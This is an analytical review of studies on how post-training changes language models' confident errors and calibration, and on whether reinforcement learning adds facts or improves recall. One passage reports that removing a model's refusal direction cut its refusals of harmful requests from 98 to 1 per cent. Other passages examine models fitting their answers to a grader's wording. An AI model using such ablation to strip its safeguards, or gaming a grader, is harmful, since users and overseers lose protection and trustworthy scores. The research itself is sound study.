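Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the confident errors of five base models and of the post-trained "instruct" versions that the same developers released. They used 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model gave its most probable answer, and a program checked it against a list of accepted names. Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's $T$ tokens:

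$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

An answer counts as confident if $\bar{p}$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, is at least 0.95. An answer can meet this threshold even if the model gave the complete answer a lower probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.88, 0.99 and 1.00 have a geometric mean of 0.955, but the probability of the complete answer is only 0.87.

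The table compares each base model with its instruct version.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Right among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,378 → 4,133 | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,885 → 5,140 | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,406 → 4,996 | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,690 → 4,766 | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,727 → 6,727 | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% |

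Confident errors became 10 to 35 times more common, but this overstates the harm to users because confident right answers also increased, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. For someone who trusts only confident answers, what matters is the share that are wrong. That share rose by a factor of 3 to 10, which is still a large loss of reliability. With Mistral 7B, it rose from 4 to 25 per cent. The user would have 3,024 more answers to rely on, but right answers account for only 58 per cent of that increase.

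Setting a stricter threshold doesn't help much. When Huang and colleagues dropped the least confident 30 per cent of these answers, accuracy among the rest rose from 74.6 to 79.1 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 73.8 to 82.0 per cent for Qwen3 8B.

Asking the model again doesn't help much either. In ten further samples with moderate randomness, Mistral repeated the same wrong answer 68 per cent of the time and Qwen3 8B 72 per cent. A measure of disagreement between samples separated right from wrong answers fairly well for base models (AUROC 0.78), but only about as well as guessing for instruct models (0.51). This is a problem for methods that use a model's consistency to build preference pairs.

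### Whether the counts are reliable

The paper gives different figures for what appear to be the same models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in a breakdown by question set and 63 in a comparison of training stages. For Qwen3 8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main results but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown. The main results and the breakdown both show at least a tenfold increase for every model, so the finding that confident errors increase seems reliable, though the exact multiples do not.

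The two sets also differ on accuracy, which falls by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training in the main results but rises by 9 to 15 in the breakdown. One possible reason for the fall is the marking. The program removes conversational filler, takes the first line of the answer and looks for an accepted name in it. A chatty model that gives the right name after the first line, or in a form missing from the list of accepted names, would be marked wrong.

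Faulty string matching explains few of the confident errors, however. Two annotators checked 500 of them, and 493 were plainly false, such as naming Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. The program had cut an answer short in only two cases and missed a valid alternative name in two more. The annotators checked only confident errors, so overall accuracy and the calibration errors that depend on it are less certain.

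Chatty answers also affect the count by making errors look less confident. An answer that begins "The official capital is" contains several words that the model could easily have replaced. Their lower probabilities pull down the geometric mean even if the model gives the name itself a probability near 1.

### Weights and chat format

Instruct models normally receive questions in a chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. To test whether this format caused the confident errors, Huang and colleagues also gave three instruct models a prompt containing only the question and a cue for the answer.

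| Model | Base | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect, but their results don't support that, because 51 per cent of the increase remained with the bare prompt in Mistral, 34 per cent in Qwen and only 15 per cent in Llama.

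Huang and colleagues call the control's bare prompt identical to the one for the base models, but the base models also received two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a name. Without these, an instruct model may write longer answers, which would lower its measured confidence and make the weights look less important than they are.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a better test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, comparing six pairs of base and instruct models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Here the bare prompt was the same for both versions, and confidence was the probability of each answer's letter, so neither string matching nor answer length could affect the result. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruct models with the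 bare prompt and 0.22 with the chat format. The change in weights therefore accounts for about five sixths of the increase. Calibration worsened even though accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the change in weights and another 1.1 with the chat format.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Which stage adds the errors

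The Allen Institute published the weights of its Tülu 3 model after every stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage confident errors appear. Huang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version at each stage. Answers averaged about three tokens throughout, so length hardly affects the comparison.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Right among confident answers |
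|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 63 | 96% |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 | 92% |
| + DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 88% |
| + reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 852 | 87% |

In total, the model gained 789 confident errors. Supervised fine-tuning added 195 of them (25 per cent), DPO 363 (46 per cent) and reinforcement learning with checked answers 231 (29 per cent). DPO added the most errors, but supervised fine-tuning multiplied them by the largest factor, 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for reinforcement learning. For a user who relies on confident answers, the first two stages did about the same harm, since accuracy among those answers fell by 3.9 points with supervised fine-tuning and 3.5 with DPO, compared with 1.9 with reinforcement learning. Each stage used different data and started from the model the previous one had produced, so these results describe Tülu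 3 rather than the training methods in general.

In the second series of models, from Mistral 7B to Zephyr, DPO seems more clearly responsible for the increase in confident errors. They fell from 186 to 13 with supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 with DPO. But the fine-tuned model answered in sentences, and its wrong answers averaged 12.5 tokens instead of 3.2. With the threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.95, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

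Huang and colleagues try to avoid the length problem by measuring certainty only on the first token, where it rose at every stage. This works for Tülu 3, whose answers usually start with the name, but less well for Zephyr. Zephyr's answers run to 29 tokens or more, so the first token may only show how certain the model is of starting with "The".

### Where the confidence appears inside the model

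Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to trace how a confident error forms. This technique converts a model's internal state partway through its layers directly into a prediction of the next token, skipping the remaining layers. Each possible token gets a raw score, or logit, and the gap between the top two logits measures how strongly the model favours the top token. A gap of 4 means the top token is about 55 times as probable as the runner-up.

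In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the logit gap between the top two tokens stayed below about 0.3 until layer 26 and then grew past 4 within a few layers. The pattern was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, and for the base and instruct models. It therefore shows at which layers confidence develops, but not why post-training makes confident wrong answers more common. A large final gap was also almost inevitable because the sample contains only confident answers, and a token with a probability of 0.95 must lead the runner-up by at least 2.9.

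When the instruct models made confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, it typically ranked 16th for Qwen and 42nd for Mistral. The TriviaQA errors therefore look more like failures to recall a fact the model holds, while many of the PopQA errors look like gaps in its knowledge.

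The model's middle layers also still contain some information about truth after DPO. Simple classifiers reading these layers distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.81, both before and after ten passes of DPO.

### A loss that never reaches zero

Huang and colleagues blame the growth in confidence on the shape of the DPO loss. If $\Delta$ is again the margin by which training has moved a pair towards its chosen answer, the slope of the loss is

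$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is negative for every finite margin, so a larger margin always reduces the loss. One argument is that a model that knows nothing about the subject of a pair can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain of the chosen answer. The margin then grows without limit and the model's uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

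The derivative is correct, but it does not establish the conclusion on its own. It never reaches zero, but it shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its magnitude is 0.05 at the start, 0.012 at a margin of 20 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50. The margin can also grow without the model becoming certain of any answer. If the chosen answer stays at a probability of 0.3 while the rejected one falls from 0.3 to 0.003, the margin rises by 4.6. The argument also concerns only pairs in the training data, whereas the confident errors occur on questions the model has never seen.

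Supervised fine-tuning shares this property with DPO, because its loss also keeps falling as the target answer's probability approaches 1. Huang and colleagues expect a milder effect from supervised fine-tuning, because people phrase things in many ways and a model can't become certain of the next word. Short factual answers can be phrased in far fewer ways, which may be why supervised fine-tuning had such a large effect in Tülu 3.

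### Capping the margin

Their remedy, Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO, stops the push once a pair's margin is large enough:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max})\big)\big], \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\Big(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\Big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The constant $M_0$ sets the maximum cap, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the cap falls as uncertainty rises. With the main settings of 3.8 and 1, and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the cap is 3.8 if the reference model is certain and 2.85 if its entropy is 3. Once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds the cap, the pair no longer changes the weights. By the time a pair reaches a cap of 2.85, its effect on the weights has already fallen to about a tenth of its initial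 strength, so the cap should matter mainly when training repeats the same pairs many times.

The results fit that expectation. Huang and colleagues trained the Mistral 7B instruct model on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes | Standard DPO: accuracy | Confident errors | ECE | Capped DPO: accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
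|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 1,745 | 0.301 | 47.6% | 1,605 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 | 47.5% | 1,612 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 | 47.5% | 1,610 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

One pass of standard DPO added only 15 confident errors, an increase of less than 1 per cent. Confident errors peaked at 2,409 after eight passes, by which time accuracy had fallen by almost four points. The cap's headline reduction of 35 per cent was measured at that peak. After one pass, the cap removed 39 errors, or 2.4 per cent. A developer could get most of the benefit by stopping early, since one pass of standard DPO left only 71 more confident errors than eight passes with the cap.

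The cap clearly limits the damage from overtraining, and it kept accuracy steady. But calibration worsened, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.279 to 0.363 even as confident errors fell. Adjusting the cap for uncertainty seems to make little difference. In a trial on 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed cap 142 and the best adjustable cap 138. On Qwen3 8B, standard DPO caused no runaway growth, and the number of confident errors was about 3 per cent higher with the cap.

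Post-training as a whole seems to increase confident errors, since the results from the five model families agree with the independent results on MMLU. The evidence that DPO's unlimited margin is the main reason is much weaker. In Tülu 3, confident errors had quadrupled before DPO began, and a single pass of DPO hardly changed a model that had already been through post-training. DPO did add many confident errors in Tülu 3, so its effect probably depends on the starting model and the preference data as well as the loss.

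### Recognising errors in finished answers

A model can also express confidence by judging an answer after writing it. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested whether DPO affects how well a model does this. Llama 3.1 8B solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then checked each of its answers and marked it pass or fail. They trained one version of the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and another on pairs of right and wrong verdicts.

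| Training | Problems solved | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both trained models flagged a much smaller share of their own errors. The baseline model flagged 40 of 59 (68%), while the trained models flagged 21 of 47 (45%) and 19 of 41 (46%). The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the samples were small, with 350 problems each for the baseline and the first trained model and 250 for the second.

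The two trained models also differ in how often their flags were correct, which these rates don't show. The model trained on verdicts rarely flagged anything, and did so less often than the untrained model, but about 68 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with 51 per cent for the untrained model. For the model trained on solutions, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. That model solved the most problems but became worse at judging its answers, perhaps partly because its remaining errors were harder to spot.

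Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on the same questions. They started from an instruct version of Qwen3 4B already trained with reinforcement learning, and used seven tasks, including trivia, mathematics and reading comprehension. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", as its confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen label. The training data included both types of question.

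| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best calibration. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence, though confidence was still too high. They say that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but it is fairer to say that these methods failed to correct the model's existing overconfidence.

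The methods differ because their training objectives favour different answers. If a model is right on 70 per cent of a group of questions, supervised fine-tuning on the verdicts has the lowest loss when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. With GRPO, where a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the average reward is highest when the model always answers "Yes". The trivia results show both patterns. The fine-tuned model's average confidence was 0.46 on a group of answers of which about 44 per cent were right, while the GRPO model's was 0.01 on a similar group. The untrained model had a confidence of 1.00 on a group with 45 per cent right.

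This result seems to contradict Tülu 3, where supervised fine-tuning quadrupled confident errors, but the training differed. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their model to judge its own answers and tested it on the same tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data gives one answer to each question, whether or not the model knows it, and contains few examples of the model being wrong. The comparison also put DPO at a disadvantage, because the rejected answer to every trivia and mathematics question was an empty string, from which a model can't learn to tell true answers from false ones.

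Calibration made the models' confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the models do this whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58 per cent of questions and got 95 per cent of the accuracy gain it would have got by looking them up for every question. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with lookups only from 25 to 31 per cent, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

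### Rewarding stated confidence

A bias in the reward model can also distort stated confidence. Leng and colleagues attached a random confidence score to each of two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when human raters had rejected the answer. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model trains the language model to state high confidence whatever it writes.

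They propose two corrections. One retrains the reward model on answers with scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence (from 0 to 1), and $w$ is 2. If $\bar{r}$ is 0.4, an answer with a reward of 1.0 earns 1.48 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.52 at 0.1. An answer with a reward of 0 earns −0.32 at a confidence of 0.9 and +0.32 at 0.1. The model therefore earns more by stating high confidence in good answers and low confidence in poor ones.

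The table shows ECE for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Test | Supervised model | Standard PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional subjects (MMLU) | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Both corrections reduced ECE on all six tests that Leng and colleagues ran in this setting, with little change in accuracy. Standard PPO did less harm here than they suggest, since it improved ECE on four of the six. But with Mistral 7B, it slightly worsened ECE on five of the six.

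A lower ECE doesn't mean the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With the adjusted reward, Llama's AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.58, about the same as under standard PPO and not far above guessing. Most of the improvement in ECE came from stating a confidence closer to the model's average accuracy. The adjusted reward is also linear in $s$, so unlike the Brier score, it favours stated confidences of 0 or 1.

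Leng and colleagues extended the first correction to DPO by adding pairs that differ only in their confidence scores. In Mistral 7B, this reduced ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reduced it to 0.21, so the new pairs account for a little more than half of the gain.

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruct models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting it as the user's reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 without any training. However, the models rated all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so this test favours anything that lowers confidence.

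### Correcting a finished model

The simplest way to correct a model's probabilities is to rescale them after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number before the model turns them into probabilities, and developers choose the number that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers. If only two answers are plausible and their logits differ by 4, the likelier answer has a probability of 0.98. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers this to 0.88, and dividing them by 4 lowers it to 0.73.

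Rescaling lowers the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, without changing which of two answers it favours. It could stop the instruct version of Mistral 7B from giving a probability of 0.95 to answers that are right only 75 per cent of the time, but it can't restore the base model's ability to pick out a group of answers that is 96 per cent right, because the instruct model mixes true and false answers even where it is most confident.

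Huang and colleagues also tested several ways of catching confident errors while the model answers. When they required each method to keep at least 97 per cent of the confident right answers, none removed more than about 8 per cent of the confident errors. Telling Qwen3 8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 75 per cent of them, but it failed the requirement because it kept only 65 per cent of the confident right answers. At these rates, the counts in the main results imply that accuracy among its confident answers would rise from 74 to about 88 per cent. That is a good trade for someone who prefers fewer but more accurate answers, and it takes only one extra sentence in the prompt. The same sentence removed only 8 per cent of the confident errors in Mistral 7B and 5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, so it needs testing on each model.

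## Testing whether training added knowledge, improved access or changed only behaviour

To separate new knowledge from better access, Yamamoto and Kawahara write accuracy as the product of two quantities, the share of facts a model stores and the share of those it produces when asked:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Pr[\text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{produced} \mid \text{stored}]$$

Suppose a model stores 60 per cent of the facts in a test and produces half of those when asked. It scores 30 per cent. Training could raise the score to 45 per cent by increasing the stored share to 90 per cent, or by increasing the share produced to 75 per cent. The formula leaves out lucky guesses. If the model guesses right on a share $G$ of the facts it doesn't store, its accuracy is

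$$SA + (1-S)\,G$$

where $S$ is the stored share and $A$ is access. The same model could then also go from 30 to 45 per cent with no change in storage or access, if $G$ rose from 0 to 37.5 per cent.

Each possible effect of training should produce a different pattern of results. New knowledge has to come from the training data, so it should raise scores on facts in that data but not on unrelated ones. Better access to existing knowledge should also help with facts absent from the data, especially those the model sometimes produced before training. If the model has only become better at signalling uncertainty, it gives no more right answers than before, and the gain disappears when it has to answer every question. A model that has learned what its rater approves should lose its gain under a different rater and do worse on questions the rater gets wrong. A mild form of this is learning to word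 answers in a way that a marking program accepts.

### Recalling facts that were not in training

*Beyond Reasoning* reports the most careful test of whether training improves access to knowledge a model already has. The researchers used GRPO to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The models had to reply with only a single name or phrase, so they couldn't improve by writing out their reasoning step by step. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't.

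To keep the training facts out of the test, the researchers found the training questions most similar to each test question, and Qwen2.5 72B judged whether any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions. They also trained the models in three other ways for comparison. Supervised fine-tuning used the reference answers. In rejection fine-tuning, the model repeatedly sampled answers and trained on the right ones. DPO paired the reference answer with the most common wrong answer among 16 samples. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

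| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| DPO | 64.4% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised one small model's score by 16 points, while DPO raised it by 0.3. The other two small models gained 13 to 14 points from reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent. Training on one question set also raised scores on the others, except for SimpleQA. Taking the most common of 32 answers sampled from the model before this training helped very little.

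The researchers attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the fact that it both keeps sampling from the current model and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Rejection fine-tuning does only the first, and DPO only the second. That explanation is plausible, but the methods also received different amounts of feedback. Reinforcement learning used grades for five answers to each of 10,000 questions in each of eight passes, or 400,000 answers in all, while DPO used one fixed pair per question. Each pair also contrasted a reference answer with the model's own, so the model could learn style instead of facts.

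The design rules out two of the possible effects. Abstaining received no credit in training or testing, so the model couldn't raise its score by signalling uncertainty better. The training data did not contain the tested facts, so the model couldn't have learned them there. The remaining possibilities are better access to what the model already knew, better guessing and a closer fit to the judge.

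### Which wrong answers became right

The researchers then looked at the test questions that each model got wrong before this training. They measured access by sampling 128 answers from the model before this training and counting the correct ones. The repair rate is the share of these questions that the trained model answered correctly.

On Natural Questions, the repair rate rose steeply with earlier access, measured by how many of 128 samples were right. It was between 6 and 13 per cent, depending on the model, when none were right, about 52 per cent when 9 to 16 were, and about 84 per cent when at least 65 were.

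The researchers also measured how often at least one of $k$ samples was right. With one or two samples, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed as $k$ grew, and by 256 samples the untrained models could usually produce the answers that training had made more likely. The researchers infer that training moved probability towards right answers that the models already gave occasionally, and did not add facts.

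Hard questions were the most useful for training. The researchers trained separate models on equally large sets of questions, grouped by how readily the original model could produce the right answer. Questions it never answered correctly in 128 samples gave 83 per cent of the gain from the full training data, compared with 70 per cent for the middle group and 31 per cent for easy questions. GRPO can learn from such hard questions because it keeps sampling answers during training. A right answer with a probability of 1 in 500 will be missing from 128 samples 77 per cent of the time, but it has about an 8 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the 40 samples drawn over eight training passes. If it appears, training makes it more likely.

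Reinforcement learning can teach a model new facts. If the model guesses the right answer to a training question by luck, the reward reinforces that answer, and the model may remember it. Rising rewards on the hardest training questions are therefore weak evidence that the model already knew the answers before training. Improvement on held-out questions is better evidence, because the model received no reward for answering them.

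SimpleQA was an exception, as the researchers' explanation predicts. OLMo 2 7B gained less than a point and the other two models lost slightly. Before training, the models answered only about 4 to 5 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so most groups of sampled answers contained no correct answer to reinforce.

### Whether the new answers are guesses

The 6 to 13 per cent repair rate for answers unseen in 128 samples could reflect better guessing, because the check for shared facts does not rule it out. The researchers removed a test question only if a training question asked about the same relation for the same subject. Under this rule, a question about who wrote *Harry Potter* could stay in the test even if the training data asked who created Hermione Granger. A model that had learned to give J. K. Rowling as the answer to questions about children's books would answer the test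 question correctly without any improvement in recall.

The narrowing gap at 256 samples doesn't rule out guessing either. A model that picked uniformly at random from 200 capitals would have a 72 per cent chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 tries. So a right answer in a large sample may show only that the list of plausible answers is short.

However, guessing from a short list is a poor explanation for the questions with no right samples. If there were 30 equally likely musical genres, 128 samples would almost certainly include the right one. If none did, the model must have strongly favoured wrong answers. Training could still have moved it to another common answer that happened to be right. For questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as the name of someone's spouse, a lucky guess is unlikely before or after training.

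The model may also have been able to produce answers that never appeared in its samples. An answer with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 128 more than a quarter of the time. Some of the repaired answers may have been only slightly less likely than those that appeared once or twice.

These repairs probably account for little of the total gain. About 18 per cent of the training questions had no right answer in 128 samples. If the share was similar in the test, a repair rate of 6 to 13 per cent would add only one to two points to the score. The 52 per cent repair rate for questions with 9 to 16 right samples is stronger evidence of better access. The right answers to these questions had a probability of about 10 per cent before training, so sampling again from the old distribution would have repaired only about 10 per cent. Training must have given the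 model a better way of choosing among its candidate answers. The model may have drawn on what it knew about the subject, though a preference for the kind of answer the judge accepts could have had a similar effect.

### How much of the gain is wording

The researchers checked the judge by having people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to pass off false answers as true. But it rejected some answers that the people accepted, and it did so less often after training:

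| Marked right by | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 45 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 14 points |
| People | 56 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 8 points |

The researchers take the closer agreement after training as a sign that the model did not exploit the judge. It could also mean that the model learned to word correct answers so that the judge recognises them, which would account for 6 of the 14 points. The 6-point estimate is very rough because the gain by human marking has a margin of error of about 13 points, with 100 answers from each stage.

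One result counts against wording as the main cause. The researchers also tried rewarding the model only when its answer exactly matched a reference. This should teach the expected wording at least as well, but Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose only from 30.2 to 32.1 per cent. As the researchers suggest, the strict rule may have made rewards too rare for the model to learn much.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measure more clearly how much an answer's wording can affect its score. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning and let it reason before answering. They scored the answers in two ways. Exact match requires the answer to be the same as a reference answer, apart from minor differences such as capital letters. For the format-tolerant score, another model picks out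 a single answer from the reply, and that answer counts as right if it contains a reference answer.

| Question set | Exact match | Gain | Format-tolerant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 27.1 | 60.1% → 70.0% | 9.9 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 12.2 | 30.7% → 34.9% | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 9.5 | 25.5% → 27.6% | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 1.5 | 3.5% → 4.1% | 0.6 |

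On TriviaQA, 17 of the 27 points came from answers moving closer to the expected form. The reward encouraged this by giving 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for an answer that contained the reference answer along with other words. The model could therefore gain as much by trimming a wordy right answer to an exact match as by replacing a wrong answer with a wordy right one.

The remaining gain of 9.9 points is still substantial, compared with 3.7 points from fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning. The gains on the other question sets were smaller, and the one on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in how the model reasoned. It often reached the right answer earlier, and they say it sometimes seemed simply to guess more accurately.

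Their tests before training show how much a model's access to its knowledge can vary. GPT-OSS-20B's format-tolerant score on TriviaQA was 45.2 per cent when they prevented it from reasoning, 60.1 with normal reasoning and 61.2 when they asked it to think step by step. None of this 16-point gain can be new knowledge, because the weights were identical in all three cases.

### Evidence from inside the models

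Researchers can also look for stored facts in the model's internal activations. Du and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions using causal tracing, which identifies the parts of a computation that affect an answer. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal state at every layer and word. They then gave it a false version with Seattle in place of Paris, and replaced one internal state at a time with its counterpart from the true version. If a replacement moved the model's answer from false towards true, that location mattered for the fact.

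The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations across seven sets of statements ranged from 0.98 to nearly 1, for both the official instruct version and a version with supervised fine-tuning only. One set used facts from the fine-tuning data. Copying states from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the original representations of facts and also develops new ones.

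The correlations between the maps are weaker evidence about new knowledge than they appear. The maps show where the models use facts, not which facts they hold, so two models could store different facts in the same layers and still have similar maps. The method also sets the lower half of the values on each map to zero, and the resulting blank areas make the maps look more alike. Most of the statements concerned simple matters, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger, so a model could learn many obscure facts, such as people's birthdays, without changing the maps much.

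Du and colleagues also looked for a direction in the model's internal states that separates true statements from false ones. They subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. The direction they found in base Llama classified the instruct model's states about as well as the instruct model's own direction, with accuracies within four percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding either direction to the instruct model's states changed its true-or-false verdicts about equally effectively. The direction for refusing harmful requests did not carry over. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95 per cent. So this kind of training can change what a model will do while leaving how it represents truth internally mostly intact. These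 were general-purpose models, however, and factual alignment might have different effects.

The work on hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* suggests that sampling can both underestimate and overestimate what a model holds. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which they chose because the answers are hard to guess. They drew 1,000 random answers to each question and tried several ways of choosing among them. The average accuracies were:

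| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's usual answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Best sample according to a classifier reading the model's internal states | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| Any right answer among the samples | 44.3% |

Adding right answers that were missing from the samples raised the classifier's accuracy by eight points. If one of these answers appeared after training, a researcher who relied on sampling could mistake it for new knowledge. But the samples contained many right answers that the classifier failed to pick out, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these were guesses. If so, counting every right answer in the samples as knowledge would overestimate what the model knows.

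The amount of hidden knowledge varied widely between models. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the best score based on output probabilities did, by 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B but only 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Better access could therefore help some models much more than others. Nobody seems to have applied this measure before and after factual alignment, though it would be a fairly direct test of what the training changed. If the model's answers improved while the classifier's ranking stayed the same, the training would probably have improved access.

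### The argument from the KL limit

There is also a theoretical argument, based on the KL penalty, that preference training can't change stored facts very much. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026.

Yamamoto and Kawahara turn this into a bound. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal solution to the training objective. It must score at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty, so

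$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

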